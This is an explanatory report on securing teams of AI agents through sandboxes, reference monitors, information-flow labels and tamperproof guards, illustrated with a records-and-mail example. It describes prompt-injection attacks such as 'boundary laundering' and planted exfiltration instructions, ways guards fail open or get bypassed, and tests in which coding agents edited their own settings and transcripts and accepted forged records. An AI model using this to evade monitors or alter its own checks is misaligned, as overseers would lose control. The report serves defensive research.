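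### What isolation costs

Isolation used to be very slow. Rushby and Randell reported that general-purpose operating systems built on security kernels ran three to ten times slower than ordinary ones. Zhao (2026) shows in *Aegis OS* that systems can now create a separate workspace quickly. Aegis OS runs each coding agent in a sandbox with its own copy of the project. Copying 1,000 files, 78.1 megabytes in total, took only 6.3 milliseconds on a Mac and 15.6 milliseconds on a Linux system, because the copies share disk space until an agent changes a file.

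Sending content by value can use many more tokens than sending a reference. Aegis OS lets agents send a reference to a stored file, which reduced the number of tokens in messages by 99.85 percent, so including the full content would take about 670 times as many. Much of this increase is unavoidable if the recipient has to read the whole file anyway, but the extra tokens are wasted when it only passes the file on.

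References in Aegis OS contain a fingerprint of the file, so the content cannot change after a guard has inspected it. A guard that could open the file would get most of the benefit of sending by value with much less overhead. However, Aegis OS lets agents in the same organisation fetch each other's stored files without approval and gives them a shared store for named values. The records-and-mail team would need checks on both the file fetches and the shared store.

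Isolation does the most harm to coordination between agents. It brings back the duplicated work and heavy message traffic that shared memory was meant to reduce. For example, if the planner learns that newsletters go out on Tuesdays, it has to send that information to the mail agent in a message.

Agents that work on separate copies also have to combine their results. Aegis OS merges their changes into the main project after a person approves them, either one at a time or for a limited period. In its tests, the merge kept all edits to different parts of a file and caught all 10 cases in which agents had changed the same lines. But other agents receive the merged changes in their next copy, so information can again pass between agents through the project. The check on merging therefore has to enforce the policy on what they may learn from each other.

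### Which policies can a monitor enforce?

Even a monitor that nothing can bypass cannot enforce every policy. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), studied monitors that watch a program's steps and can only allow the next step or stop the program. Schneider proved that they can enforce only safety properties. A safety property can be checked on each run separately, and a run that breaks it does so at a definite step, after which nothing can repair the damage. In symbols, if a run σ breaks the policy, there is some step i such that:

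(the first i steps of σ) + τ breaks the policy, for every continuation τ

"The mail agent never opens a customer file" is a safety property, because opening one breaks the rule whatever happens next.

Whether a message reveals something about a customer file depends on what the agent would have written if the file had been different, so nobody can determine it from one run. A ban on information flow is therefore not a safety property. For the same reason, a monitor that examines one run at a time could not detect the scheduling assistant's violation.

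A monitor can still prevent information flow by enforcing a stricter rule. One of Schneider's examples forbids a program from sending anything after it reads a file. Schneider noted that this works only if the developer has identified every way to send a message, some of which may be hidden deep inside the system. Isolation removes this difficulty by leaving only the channels the monitor covers.

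The rule is too strict for the records agent, which could then never report on a file it had opened. A canonical interface is a compromise that still lets the agent send one of a few fixed texts.

*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) showed that monitors can enforce more policies if they can hold back an action and carry it out later, as well as allow it or stop the agent. Suppose every email to a customer needs an entry in an audit log, and the agent may write the entry before or after it sends the email. If the agent sends the email first, a monitor that can't hold it must either stop the agent, which would prevent legitimate work, or allow the email, knowing that the agent may never write the entry. A monitor that can hold the email waits for the entry and then releases both.

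Ligatti and colleagues proved that such monitors can enforce a class of policies called renewal properties. A run that never ends satisfies a renewal property exactly when it keeps returning to a point where everything so far is acceptable. Every safety property is a renewal property. The proof assumes that doing nothing is acceptable and that the monitor can decide whether any finite run is acceptable.

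Holding an action does not work if the agent needs its real result. For example, the agent cannot read a customer's reply to an email that the monitor is still holding. Holding actions also does not make information flow enforceable, because the monitor still judges one run at a time.

### How Kairos holds effects

*Kairos* applies these ideas to agents. It runs an agent in a virtual machine and a monitor on the host computer. Outgoing changes to the working folder, network requests and similar actions, which it calls effects, must each pass the monitor. Effects reach the monitor in the same form whether they come from a command the agent runs or a script it writes.

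The monitor can release an effect, refuse it or defer the decision. How it holds a deferred effect depends on the type:

- File changes go into a separate layer, which the agent sees as if the changes were real.
- A request that changes something elsewhere waits at the monitor, and the agent continues with a stand-in reply.
- A request for information needs a decision before it goes out, because the agent has to have the answer.

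For example, a software project's setup guide may tell an agent to install a script that runs whenever someone saves a new version. Such scripts are common and usually harmless. Kairos holds the script in the separate layer and lets the agent continue. When the script later tries to send a private key to an outsider, the monitor blocks the request and discards the script. A monitor that had to allow or block the script as soon as the agent wrote it would not have had this evidence.

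The monitor follows a written policy. It refuses any effect that a rule forbids. It releases an effect if the values that control the effect, such as a recipient or a command, come from a trusted source and the destination is allowed to receive the data. It defers everything else to what the paper calls an oracle, which can be a person or, as in the tests, a language model. The oracle cannot overrule a refusal.

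Even if the agent is completely hostile, this design guarantees that every effect passes through the monitor, that no effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it, and that refused effects never become visible outside. These guarantees depend on the virtual machine having no other channels, and on the host and monitor working correctly. They do not ensure that the monitor or the oracle makes the right decision.

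### How well Kairos worked

The paper reports tests of those decisions on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks hidden in material that agents read. The table shows the results with GPT-4.1 as the agent. CaMeL is a defence that turns the task into a fixed program before the agent reads anything untrusted, and Progent uses the task to derive a policy on tool calls.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
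|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0 percent | 82.7 percent |
| Progent | 11.5 percent | 78.2 percent |
| CaMeL | 0.2 percent | 38.0 percent |
| Kairos, refusing every deferred effect | About the same as full Kairos | 42.7 percent |
| Kairos | 2.7 percent | 85.1 percent |

The fourth row shows that the written policy provided most of the security. Holding effects and consulting the oracle doubled the number of completed tasks without a measurable increase in successful attacks. Each configuration ran only once, so the small lead over the undefended agent on harmless tasks may be due to chance.

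Kairos performed worse on open-ended tasks. On a second benchmark, AgentDyn, it allowed only 1.7 percent of attacks, but the agent completed 37.1 percent of tasks under attack, compared with 55.5 percent for an undefended agent. Tasks that continued past one held effect kept 90 percent of their usefulness, while those that continued past two or more kept 62 percent. On a third benchmark, where the attacker rewrote its text to get past the defence, 8.8 percent of attacks succeeded, compared with 52.4 percent without a defence. The attacker could observe only whether each attempt worked, so a better-informed attacker might succeed more often.

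The monitor added about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.2 to each network request, which is negligible compared with the time a model takes to respond. Calls to the oracle increased token use by 17.7 percent in harmless runs and 33.6 percent in runs under attack.

The security tests did not use the virtual machine. The benchmarks simulate their tools in memory, so an adapter translated each tool call into an event for the monitor. The results therefore measure the quality of the monitor's decisions but do not test the strength of the boundary. The benchmarks also tested agents working alone.

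A company that used Kairos for the records-and-mail team would have to keep the agents' folders separate. Kairos tracks what an agent reads but decides only on what goes out, and it treats the working folder as cleared for data of any sensitivity. If the two agents shared that folder, Kairos could act only when the mail agent tried to send a complaint on, which is too late for the company's policy. With separate folders, the records agent would have to send the complaint out of its machine as a request, and the company could list the mail agent as a destination that may not receive customer data.

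### AgentSandbox and AgenticOS

AgentSandbox, the framework of Zhang and colleagues, separates agents mainly in time, like the second of Rushby and Randell's four methods. The system discards each temporary agent after its task, so harmful instructions cannot survive in that agent's context. The temporary agent's final response can still pass what it learned to the long-lived agent, so a filter checks that response too. If a request for personal data seems excessive, the system can withhold the data until the user gives a reason.

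AgenticOS, proposed by Zhao and colleagues, restricts what an agent can express. Before an agent starts, it submits a manifest, a list of the data, tools and destinations its task requires. The system builds a sandbox containing only the operations on the list, such as "fetch a document" or "send a message". An agent that has not declared network access has no network functions to call. A gateway outside the sandbox holds passwords and keys and carries out approved operations.

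| | Kairos | AgentSandbox | AgenticOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the checks receive | File operations and network requests | Requests for personal data, exchanges with outside services, final responses | Named operations with labelled data |
| Trust in the agent | None for the three guarantees | Assumes that the user's own agent is benign | None |
| Works with existing agents | Yes, without changes | Developers must control the agent's design | Ordinary software needs rewriting |
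| Evidence | Three benchmarks and measured overhead | Tests of usefulness and attack success | A design without measurements |

AgenticOS would give its monitor more meaningful information than Kairos, but it would also have greater drawbacks. Each operation may pass through several layers, and traditional programs would need changes to run inside the sandbox. Permitted operations can also combine into a violation. An agent might fetch a confidential document, summarise it and upload the summary, with permission for each step. Zhao and colleagues therefore also propose tracking where data goes.

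### Bytes without meaning

A monitor at the edge of a virtual machine receives file contents and network traffic. These may not show that one request pays an invoice and another sends a reminder, a difference that is obvious in a message or a named tool call. Kairos can therefore express fewer rules than a tool gate, and it leaves the remaining decisions to the oracle. The oracle has to read untrusted text, so an attacker can try to influence its decisions through that text. In most of the successful attacks on the third benchmark, the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the oracle treated the document's instructions as the user's.

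Like *OpenAgentFlow*, Kairos recognises data by matching values, so it can miss a complaint that an agent has reworded. Its authorisation rules assume that the agent does not deliberately disguise data.

A message guard could help here because it can interpret the text. The boundary would ensure that everything reached a check, and the guard would judge the content. Schneider's results support this arrangement for monitors that can only allow or stop an action, because such monitors used together enforce all of their policies at once. The combination would still make the guard's errors on free text.

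### Services outside the sandbox

Agents in separate sandboxes usually share a model provider. Kairos records traffic to the provider but always lets it through, on the assumption that the provider is not working with an attacker. This leaves the actions of hosted tools unchecked. A company can close the gap by turning off hosted tools or running the model inside the sandbox.

Agents can also communicate through outside services, however good the sandboxes are. The company can restrict each agent to a short list of services, but every service on more than one agent's list needs a check on reads as well as writes.

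### When the isolation fails

Isolation software and the hardware beneath it can both contain flaws. Kairos assumes that agents cannot escape from the virtual machine and does not try to prevent covert channels. AgenticOS assumes reliable hardware isolation, but Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that errors in memory management or in the control of direct memory access could still let an agent escape. Rushby described a separation kernel that avoided the second danger by banning direct memory access.

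A service inside the boundary can be just as dangerous, as OpenAI's package store showed. Developers may also weaken isolation. Aegis OS, for instance, protects the host only if developers disable or intercept the coding agent's built-in tools for running commands and writing files. Otherwise, the agent can work outside its sandbox without exploiting any flaw.

The company should therefore repeat the cutting test whenever it adds a tool or changes the sandbox. When messages are disconnected and each agent has its own private copy of every shared service, nothing the records agent does should change what the mail agent receives. If something does, the design missed a route. Passing the test is weaker evidence, because the test covers only the actions the company tried, whereas Rushby's method requires a proof for every possible action.

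## Can labels on the data do what message checks cannot?

An information-flow label is a tag on data that records who may read it and whether it comes from a trusted source. The system copies the label to everything derived from that data and checks it against the policy when an agent tries to read or send any of it. The label stays the same if an agent rewords the text or saves it to a file instead of sending it in a message, so labels can stop leaks that a message guard would miss. But they work only on routes where the system carries and checks them.

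### Noninterference

Labels are a practical approximation of noninterference, a property that Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined in 1982. One part of a system is noninterfering with another, as SRI explains, if nothing it does can influence what the other later observes. To apply this to the records-and-mail team, let w be any sequence of actions by the three agents, and let purge(w) be the same sequence without the records agent's actions. Noninterference requires that:

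view(w) = view(purge(w))

Here "view" is everything the mail agent observes. This rule would forbid the records agent even to report that it has finished a step. The company's policy concerns the customer files, so a better version compares two possible sets of files, F₁ and F₂, while all other inputs, x, stay the same:

view(F₁, x) = view(F₂, x)

Language models are partly random, so *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) compares the probabilities of what an observer could see, rather than comparing single outcomes.

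Both equations apply whatever route information takes, so they cover messages, files and ticket statuses alike. Schneider's work showed that no monitor can test them by watching one run. A labeling system instead gives a customer file's label to anything that might depend on that file. This rule is stricter than the equations, but the system can check it during a single run.

### How labels combine

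A secrecy label can be a list of permitted readers. A trust label records whether an outsider could have influenced the data. When an agent combines two pieces of data, only parties that may read both can read the result, and the result is trusted only if both pieces are. *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that keep data between tasks, writes this as:

(c₁, i₁) ⊔ (c₂, i₂) = (c₁ ⊔ c₂, i₁ ⊓ i₂)

Each c is a secrecy label and each i is a trust label. The result takes the stricter secrecy and the lower trust. For example, if the planner and the records agent may read a complaint, and the records agent and the mail agent may read a staff rota, then only the records agent may read a note that draws on both.

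Mixing data can only make labels stricter, so the system needs a way to make exceptions. Declassification is a decision to let more parties read something, such as a manager's approval to disclose a complaint. Endorsement is a decision to treat untrusted data as trusted.

### One complaint, from file to email

Suppose the company labels every customer file "planner and records agent only, untrusted", because customers write some of the contents. The records agent handles a complaint about a late delivery and saves a note for later. The next day, the planner asks the mail agent to send a newsletter about delivery times.

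| Step | Label on the data | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| The records agent opens the file | Planner and records agent only, untrusted | Allows it |
| The records agent writes a summary in its own words | The same | Copies the label to the summary |
| The records agent saves the summary in the memory store | The same | Stores the label with the note |
| The mail agent searches the store for "delivery" | The same | Leaves the note out of the results |

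The only message to the mail agent was a harmless request for a newsletter, so even a perfect message guard would have let it through. The label stops the leak when the mail agent searches the store, without the system having to recognise the complaint from its wording.

Some systems check labels only when an agent calls a tool. In such a system, the mail agent would read the note, its draft would inherit the label, and the email tool would block the draft. That protects the customer from outsiders, but it comes too late to enforce the company's policy because the mail agent has already read the note.

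The company still needs all six checks on the routes into the mail agent. Labels give those checks reliable information about where the data came from, as long as every shared object stores its labels.

### Labels and language models

Anything in a language model's context (the text it has received so far) can influence what it writes, so a cautious system gives each output the combined label of the whole context. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), reading one sensitive record gives an agent's whole context the highest secrecy label. After opening a single customer file, the records agent could no longer send the mail agent anything, even "step finished".

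Microsoft's FIDES, the system in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, reduces this problem by keeping restricted data out of the main model's context. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise three emails and send the summary to a colleague:

1. The agent fetches the emails. Strangers may have written them, so FIDES stores the text in a variable and shows the main model only the variable's name.
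2. The main model asks a second, quarantined model to summarise the variable. The quarantined model has no tools, and FIDES puts its summary in another variable with the same label.
3. The main model asks the message tool to send that variable to the colleague.
4. Before the tool runs, FIDES checks that only trusted text influenced the decision to send, and that the colleague may read the emails.

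An instruction hidden in an email could spoil the summary, but it could not change the recipient.

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2025, fixes the whole plan in advance. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, a privileged model receives only the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools, while a quarantined model extracts information from untrusted material. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and permitted readers and checks the tags before every tool call.

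### The cost in completed tasks

With its policies on, FIDES stopped every genuine attack in AgentDojo, but many harmless tasks also failed. On the banking tasks, an ordinary agent running GPT-4o completed 98.8 percent without checks and 37.5 percent with label checks, while FIDES completed 52.5 percent with label checks. Across all four types of task, FIDES's completion rate was higher than that of the ordinary agent with checks, by 8 percentage points on GPT-4o and by 16 on o1, a stronger reasoning model.

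Garby and colleagues tested CaMeL on newer models and compared it with Randori, their own agent. Randori runs in a small programming language that labels every value. They proved a form of noninterference for every program in the language that makes no endorsements, and a computer checked the proof. The table shows the percentage of harmless banking tasks completed:

| Agent | GPT-5.2 | MiMo-v2.5 |
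|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | 66.7 | 70.8 |
| CaMeL, policies on | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| Randori, policies on | 75.0 | 64.6 |
| Randori, policies on, no endorsement | Not tested | 54.2 |

Each figure comes from 16 tasks run three times, with a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points, so only the large differences are informative. Part of Randori's lead may come from enforcing only some of CaMeL's policies.

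CaMeL's policies made little difference to security in this test. Even with them off, only 5 of 622 completed attack runs succeeded, because fixing the plan in advance stops most attacks. In about two-thirds of the task-attack pairs, the plan would never contain the tool call the attacker needed. But these tests only measure resistance to attackers. The company would still need secrecy labels to stop a careless plan from copying a complaint into the shared folder.

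### When one agent instructs another

Protecting each agent separately does not protect the team. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a team of three agents that each ran CaMeL. A coordinator obtained job applicants' details from a database agent and asked a notification agent to send a summary to a colleague. Someone had planted an instruction in the database to email the details to an outsider. The first two agents treated the database text as untrusted and followed their plans. But the coordinator's request to the notification agent included the summary, which contained the planted instruction. The notification agent treated the whole request as a trusted instruction and emailed the details to the outsider as well as the colleague.

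Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They proved that it can happen in any team of this kind that has a tool returning untrusted data and lets agents freely pass tool results to each other. Their fix, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into instructions and data. The interpreter rejects the instructions if they depend on any tool result. The data keeps its labels and stays hidden from the receiving agent's planning model.

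This is a check on messages, but it examines where the text came from instead of what it means. It worked well in tests with five models, each facing 949 attacked tasks:

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded, average |
|---|---|
| None | 12.9 percent |
| CaMeL in each agent | 0.2 percent |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0 percent |

When CaMeL ran in each agent, every attack that got past it used boundary laundering. On a separate set of 112 industrial tasks, running CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points.

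These figures leave out the effect of secrecy labels, because the researchers ran CaMeL without policies on what data each tool may receive. The records-and-mail team would need such policies, which roughly halved the number of completed tasks in Garby and colleagues' tests.

Multi-CaMeL also covers only teams in which each agent takes requests from a single parent. Peters-Gill and colleagues leave shared memory and direct communication between equals to future work. Other designs carry labels through some of these routes:

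- *SafeFlow* (2026) copies labels along both messages and retrievals from memory.
- *MemLineage* (2026) attaches the label to the memory entry, so it lasts from one session to the next. The paper warns that without cryptographic protection, someone who can write to the store could change the labels.
- *AgentKernel* (2026) keeps memories private by default and never shares highly sensitive ones automatically.

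### Labels that spread too far

The usual objection to labels is that they spread until agents can hardly do anything. The fall from 98.8 to 37.5 percent in the FIDES tests shows that this is a serious problem. Its severity depends on the task, because hiding data in variables helps much less when the agent has to read the data to decide what to do next. In AgentDojo, 44 percent of banking tasks but only 5 percent of office tasks require the agent to choose tool calls based on what it reads.

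The company can limit the spread by starting a new conversation for each customer file or by having a temporary agent do the reading. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), such an agent returns a labelled result, which the main agent can pass on without reading. The main agent's label rises only if it opens the result.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests labels that estimate how much information an output contains about each source. These labels would be less restrictive, but because the estimates can be wrong, they would lack the certainty that makes labels better than a guard's judgement.

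### Who may remove a label?

The records agent's work is useful only if some of its results reach the mail agent, so someone has to decide what to declassify. SafeFlow releases data if the task needs it and the recipient is authorised, and it doesn't let a model's explanation remove a label. But a person still has to write the rules about what each task needs.

Randori lets a language model endorse data, but only while it writes the plan, before it has read anything untrusted. Two of 1,296 attacks succeeded, both on a task that told the agent to read a file and make the payment it described. The model had endorsed the file's contents in its plan, and the attacker had replaced the file. Without endorsement, Randori blocks the attack but can't do the legitimate task either. However, Garby and colleagues proved that endorsing untrusted data cannot weaken the protection of secrets.

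Asking a manager to approve every release would be safer at first, but people who approve requests all day tend to stop reading them. The company could instead declassify the numbers of standard letters automatically and ask the manager only about free text.

### Where labels get lost

An outside service usually stores text without its label. If the records agent writes part of a complaint in a ticket tool run by another company, the text comes back unlabelled when the mail agent opens the ticket. The company using the agents could put its own software in front of the tool to record a label for each field. Otherwise, it could give everything that comes back from the tool the strictest label of anything it has sent there, but this would make labels spread even faster.

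Labels can also be wrong from the start. FIDES uses an email's sender and recipients to infer who may read it, although someone may have shared it more widely. Errors in the tracking software can remove labels too. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter treated untrusted text as trusted after a program inserted it into a longer string.

### Decisions and timing

Labels follow data as agents copy it, but a decision based on secret data can reveal it without copying it. Suppose a program starts with the public value "complaint: yes" and changes it to "no" if the customer's file contains no complaint. If the file does contain a complaint, the program leaves the value alone, so the value keeps its public label even though it reveals the complaint. Garby and colleagues found this weakness in CaMeL. Their language prevents it by stopping any program that tries to change a public value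 because of a secret one.

Stopping a program can itself reveal information, since an observer may notice that nothing arrived. One refusal reveals little, but CaMeL reruns failed programs, and its tracking does not cover this retry loop. Repeated attempts could therefore reveal a secret bit by bit. Randori instead corrects its program in a simulated environment before using any real data.

FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which covers the copying of data but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of tool calls. It deliberately leaves those decisions untracked, because under full noninterference an agent that had read a secret could no longer use almost any tool with publicly visible effects. The guarantee also excludes timing, so timing channels need the rate limits and batching that covert-channel analysis suggests.

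### Comparing an agent with one that ignores attacks

Noninterference rejects many useful agents. For example, an assistant that answers meeting requests with its user's free times discloses private data by design. Declassification can allow this disclosure, but someone has to write a rule for each task. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) avoids both problems with mechanised definitions, which a computer can use to check proofs.

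Dongol compares the agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys instructions in untrusted material. A leak is a pair of secrets that an attacker can tell apart by what it observes, after sending the same input in both cases. The agent is relatively secure if:

leaks of the agent with its monitor ⊆ leaks of the reference agent with the same monitor

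The agent and the reference agent must start with the same memory and trusted inputs. If a malicious email makes an assistant send its user's calendar, this does not count as a new leak, because a genuine meeting request would also have revealed it. If the email makes the assistant send a password reset code, the assistant is not relatively secure, because the reference agent would never send one.

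The main result is that **an agent is relatively secure, whatever its plan, if the monitor withdraws every tool that a hidden instruction could call as soon as the agent reads anything untrusted, and never gives those tools back.** The proof assumes that each hidden instruction causes only one tool call, and that secrets and the monitor's responses do not affect when the model obeys. It covers an attacker who sees the contents and order of the agent's visible calls but not their timing. Dongol also proved that one can verify the agent and the monitor separately, so a single proof about a monitor can apply to many plans.

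The rule severely restricts the records agent. Customers write parts of the files, so after opening one, the agent would lose access to any tool that a hidden instruction could misuse, perhaps including the one that saves its summary. Relative security does not measure this loss, so a monitor that refused everything would satisfy it.

Dongol also judged 25 small example agents. One with CaMeL-style tags leaked when its plan sent "1" or "0" depending on a tagged answer, because each digit was public even though the choice between them was not. Another agent was secure with either an inbox or a tool for fetching web pages alone, but it leaked with both, so a company can't establish that an agent is secure by approving its tools one at a time.

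The definition can also accept a serious leak. Suppose the reference agent tells anyone whether their guess at a secret is right. Someone could then distinguish any two secrets by guessing one of them, so an agent that an attacker tricks into revealing the whole secret still counts as relatively secure. Dongol gives a stricter definition that rejects the tricked agent, and the rule about withdrawing tools satisfies this stricter definition.

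The proofs assume seven things about the software around the agent. One is complete mediation, which means the model reaches tools and untrusted sources only through the monitor. Another is that starting a new session removes everything the model kept from untrusted material, which is false if a memory store carries notes between sessions. Dongol also leaves multi-agent systems and side channels out of scope. The records-and-mail team therefore could not rely on these proofs as they stand, and even a version for several agents would require the company to establish complete mediation first.

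## Can the guard be protected from tampering and shown to be complete?

A company can protect a guard from tampering by keeping the guard's code, rules and keys out of the agents' reach. Showing that the guard checks everything is harder, because it requires a complete list of the operations that need a check, and agents that write code or acquire tools can add to that list while they work. Both problems come from Anderson's requirements that a reference monitor be tamperproof, always invoked and small enough to analyse.

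### Guards within the agents' reach

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, a free set of packages for controlling agents, can add policy checks as middleware that runs "in the same process" as the agent (Microsoft, 2026). Code in one process shares memory, so a tool that runs code there could change the guard's rules or switch it off. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* classes the toolkit as application-layer middleware, not as operating system or hardware isolation, and recommends containers and network policies beneath it.

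The standard fix is to run the guard as a separate program. Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit* (mosiddi, 2026) describes running the policy engine in a sidecar, a second container next to the agent's. This protects the engine's memory, but the agent's own program may still control when the engine is called. If the agent's container also holds the email password, code running there can send an email without going through the sidecar, so the password must be kept only in the guard's container. The toolkit does not track which passwords and keys an agent holds, so an agent that receives an email key for one task still has it during the next. Microsoft recommends short-lived keys from an external secret manager.

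The same post describes trust scores that determine what each agent may do. With the thresholds it gives, an agent that scores 900 or more out of 1,000 can modify policies. Developers can change this, and would need to for the guard to be tamperproof, because otherwise an agent it checks could rewrite its rules.

A separate container also doesn't help if agents can edit the files the guard depends on. *Ring-0 by Default* tested three coding agents: Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. With approval prompts turned off, each agent changed its own settings file in all five of its runs, although the researchers did not test whether the changes took effect. Claude Code and Codex CLI could also rewrite their transcripts, the records of what they had done. When the researchers added a forged record to a saved transcript and resumed the session, each of the three agents loaded it as a message from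 the user in all eight of its runs. A guard that reads the transcript for context would receive the forgery too.

To prevent this, a company can make settings read-only for the agents' accounts and have an outside program keep a log that agents cannot edit. The program that resumes a session can compare the saved file's fingerprint with one stored elsewhere. Approvals that expire also need a clock outside the agents' control, because the coding agents accepted a false time from a tool in all 15 runs.

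A guard can also stop working without any sign of trouble. Microsoft's toolkit refuses an action if an error occurs while it is evaluating the policy, but it allows every action if it has loaded no policies. A dashboard can then show the agent as "governed" although no rule applies. Strict mode prevents this by refusing any action that no rule allows.

Finally, the guard's commands have to take effect. In the tests of coding agents, Claude Code's stop command reported success, but the process kept running. A guard that stops agents should confirm with the operating system that the process and any processes it started have ended.

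### When the guard is a language model

Claude Code and Codex CLI can both use a language model to approve actions. *Ring-0 by Default* found that both monitors read the text of the proposed action, and that Codex CLI's also reads tool output and the agent's own justification, so the agent supplies much of the evidence for its own approval. Codex CLI then stores the verdict in a file the agent can write to, so the agent could alter the record of the decision.

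Both monitors blocked the action every time in simulations of five technical faults, including empty replies and dropped connections. The experiment did not test text written to persuade a monitor to approve something harmful, so it does not measure how often that would work. In the tests of Kairos, however, the model that made the deferred decisions sometimes treated a document's instructions as if they came from the user.

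A good repair is to let ordinary code decide first and allow the model only to add refusals. Text that persuades the model can then prevent those added refusals, but it can't release an email the code refused. The model should also receive facts from records the agents can't edit, rather than the agent's justification.

This arrangement also helps with Anderson's third requirement, because people can analyse a short set of rules completely, which they can't do with a language model. The arrangement works only for rules that code can express.

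### Who sent the message?

A policy that treats the planner and the records agent differently needs a reliable way to tell which of them sent a message. Often the only evidence is a name that the surrounding program adds as text. Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* lists spoofed identities as a weakness in communication between agents.

*Ring-0 by Default* tested whether a sub-agent could forge a sender label in its report to the main agent. Claude Code rewrote the false label, and Gemini CLI enclosed the report in a data format that kept the false label separate from the real one. Codex CLI passed the report on unchanged, so the false label looked exactly like a genuine one. The test did not measure whether the false label affected what the model did. Careful formatting is enough if one trusted program delivers every message, but it does not authenticate the sender to anyone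 else.

Digital signatures can identify which agent sent a message. Microsoft's toolkit can give each agent a signing key, and checking a signature takes 1 to 3 milliseconds. But a key identifies an agent only if other agents can't read it. Keys are often kept in environment variables, and with all three coding agents, one process could read another's environment variables if both ran under the same user account. The records-and-mail team should therefore run each agent under its own account or in its own container.

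The policy also has to use the right identity prefixes. Agent identities start with "did:mesh" in the toolkit's Python and .NET versions, and with "did:agentmesh" in its TypeScript, Rust and Go versions. A rule written for one prefix does not match agents with the other. If the rule forbids an action and the system allows actions by default, the unmatched agents can still take that action.

A guard that rewrites messages invalidates the sender's signature, so it has to check the original and sign the new version. If each agent's software accepts only messages with the guard's signature, it will also reject any message that bypassed the guard. But the signature does not show whether the message is true.

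Some companies send messages through outside brokers that decrypt them on the way. *MIRROR* (Lun, Kolte and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to detect changes to these messages without managing signing keys. With five routes, the sender puts the full message and its fingerprint on three and the fingerprint alone on the other two. The recipient accepts the message only if the same fingerprint arrives by more than half of the five routes. A broker that changes the message can also compute a new fingerprint, so the protection depends entirely on a majority of the routes being honest.

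In tests, no attack succeeded when two of the five routes were compromised, and every attack succeeded when three were. But the test routes all shared one backend, so the tests did not show that real routes fail independently. If one provider carries three of the five routes, compromising that provider defeats the design. For three agents inside one company, signatures are simpler and require fewer assumptions.

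### How researchers checked Linux's hooks

Even a guard that is protected from tampering may not always be invoked. The best precedent for checking whether it is comes from Linux Security Modules (LSM), a framework that lets administrators choose a Linux computer's access policy. Its developers inserted hooks by hand throughout the kernel, the core of the operating system. Each hook checks whether the chosen policy allows an operation before the kernel performs it on an object such as a file. Placing hooks this deep helps ensure that the kernel uses the same object that was checked. But the checks are spread across the kernel instead of being made at a single entry point, so a missing hook is easy to overlook.

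Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger (2002), in *Using CQUAL for Static Analysis of Authorization Hook Placement*, looked for gaps in the source code without running it. They listed 12 types of kernel data, including files, processes and network sockets, and treated every read or write of a field in these types as an operation that needs a check. They then proceeded as follows:

1. Mark each variable of a listed type as "unchecked".
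2. Change the mark to "checked" once a hook has approved the object.
3. Require the "checked" mark wherever the kernel performs a listed operation.
4. Have an analysis program report every path on which an unchecked object reaches such an operation.

The program reported 524 paths in four parts of Linux 2.4.9. Most were false alarms, many of them from functions that only counted references or set up empty structures. Excluding those functions left 126 paths.

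One real error was in file locking. The kernel checked a file, then looked it up again by number before locking it. In between, a program could make the number refer to a different file, so the kernel could lock one it had not checked. Zhang and colleagues published a patch, which later kernels included. Ordinary testing would probably have missed this error, because well-behaved programs do not change which file the number refers to at that moment.

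The same team also studied the kernel while it was running. Edwards, Jaeger and Zhang (2002), in *Runtime Verification of Authorization Hook Placement for the Linux Security Modules Framework*, assumed that most hooks were in the right place and looked for inconsistencies. They found several:

- An older version of the command that sets a process's groups had no hook, although the current version did.
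- Some commands could change which process receives signals about a file, or which signal it receives, without the check that normally protects these settings.
- The kernel checked permission at each ordinary read of a file but not when a program read it through a memory mapping, which makes a file available as part of the program's memory. A program could therefore continue to read a file after losing permission.

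LSM's developers patched the first two. For the third, they ruled out memory-mapping any file that needs a check on every read, rather than adding a check.

Each method made up for a weakness in the other. The source-code analysis could follow paths that no test had run, but it was poor at working out which permission an operation needed. The runtime study could compare the permissions actually checked, but only in code that ran, and one standard benchmark ran about 20 percent of the kernel.

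Both studies were possible because the researchers could list a fixed set of data types and find every use of them in the source code. They assumed that programs could reach other sensitive data only through the listed types, so the check could miss some accesses if the list was incomplete.

### What can replace the fixed list?

A list of an agent's tools is a poor guide to what the agent can do if one of the tools runs code. A script can read files, contact servers and start other programs, all under the single entry "run a command". An agent that can install tools can also add entries to the list. Existing checks are also hard to find because they are often scattered across prompts, framework code, classifiers and policy engines, according to Microsoft, which proposes a common specification for them.

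A lower layer can provide a fixed list of operations to check. An agent's scripts can affect the outside world only through the operations its sandbox offers, such as opening a file or making a network connection. The sandbox's developers control that list and can check each entry, as Son did with the 59 paths of an experimental operating system. The drawback, as with Kairos, is that these operations may not reveal an action's meaning. Tool gates can supply that meaning for the actions they recognise, while the sandbox catches everything else.

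The other solution is to keep the higher-level list fixed by forbidding agents from writing code or adding tools. Anderson's query system was secure for this reason. This solution would suit the records-and-mail team, whose agents need only a few tools and have no reason to write programs.

Reading documentation helps start a list but isn't enough to complete it. *Ring-0 by Default* compared 116 operating-system mechanisms with their equivalents in agents, mostly using documents and source code. Experiments on 25 of them changed two of the conclusions and refined seven.

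### Checking a workflow before it runs

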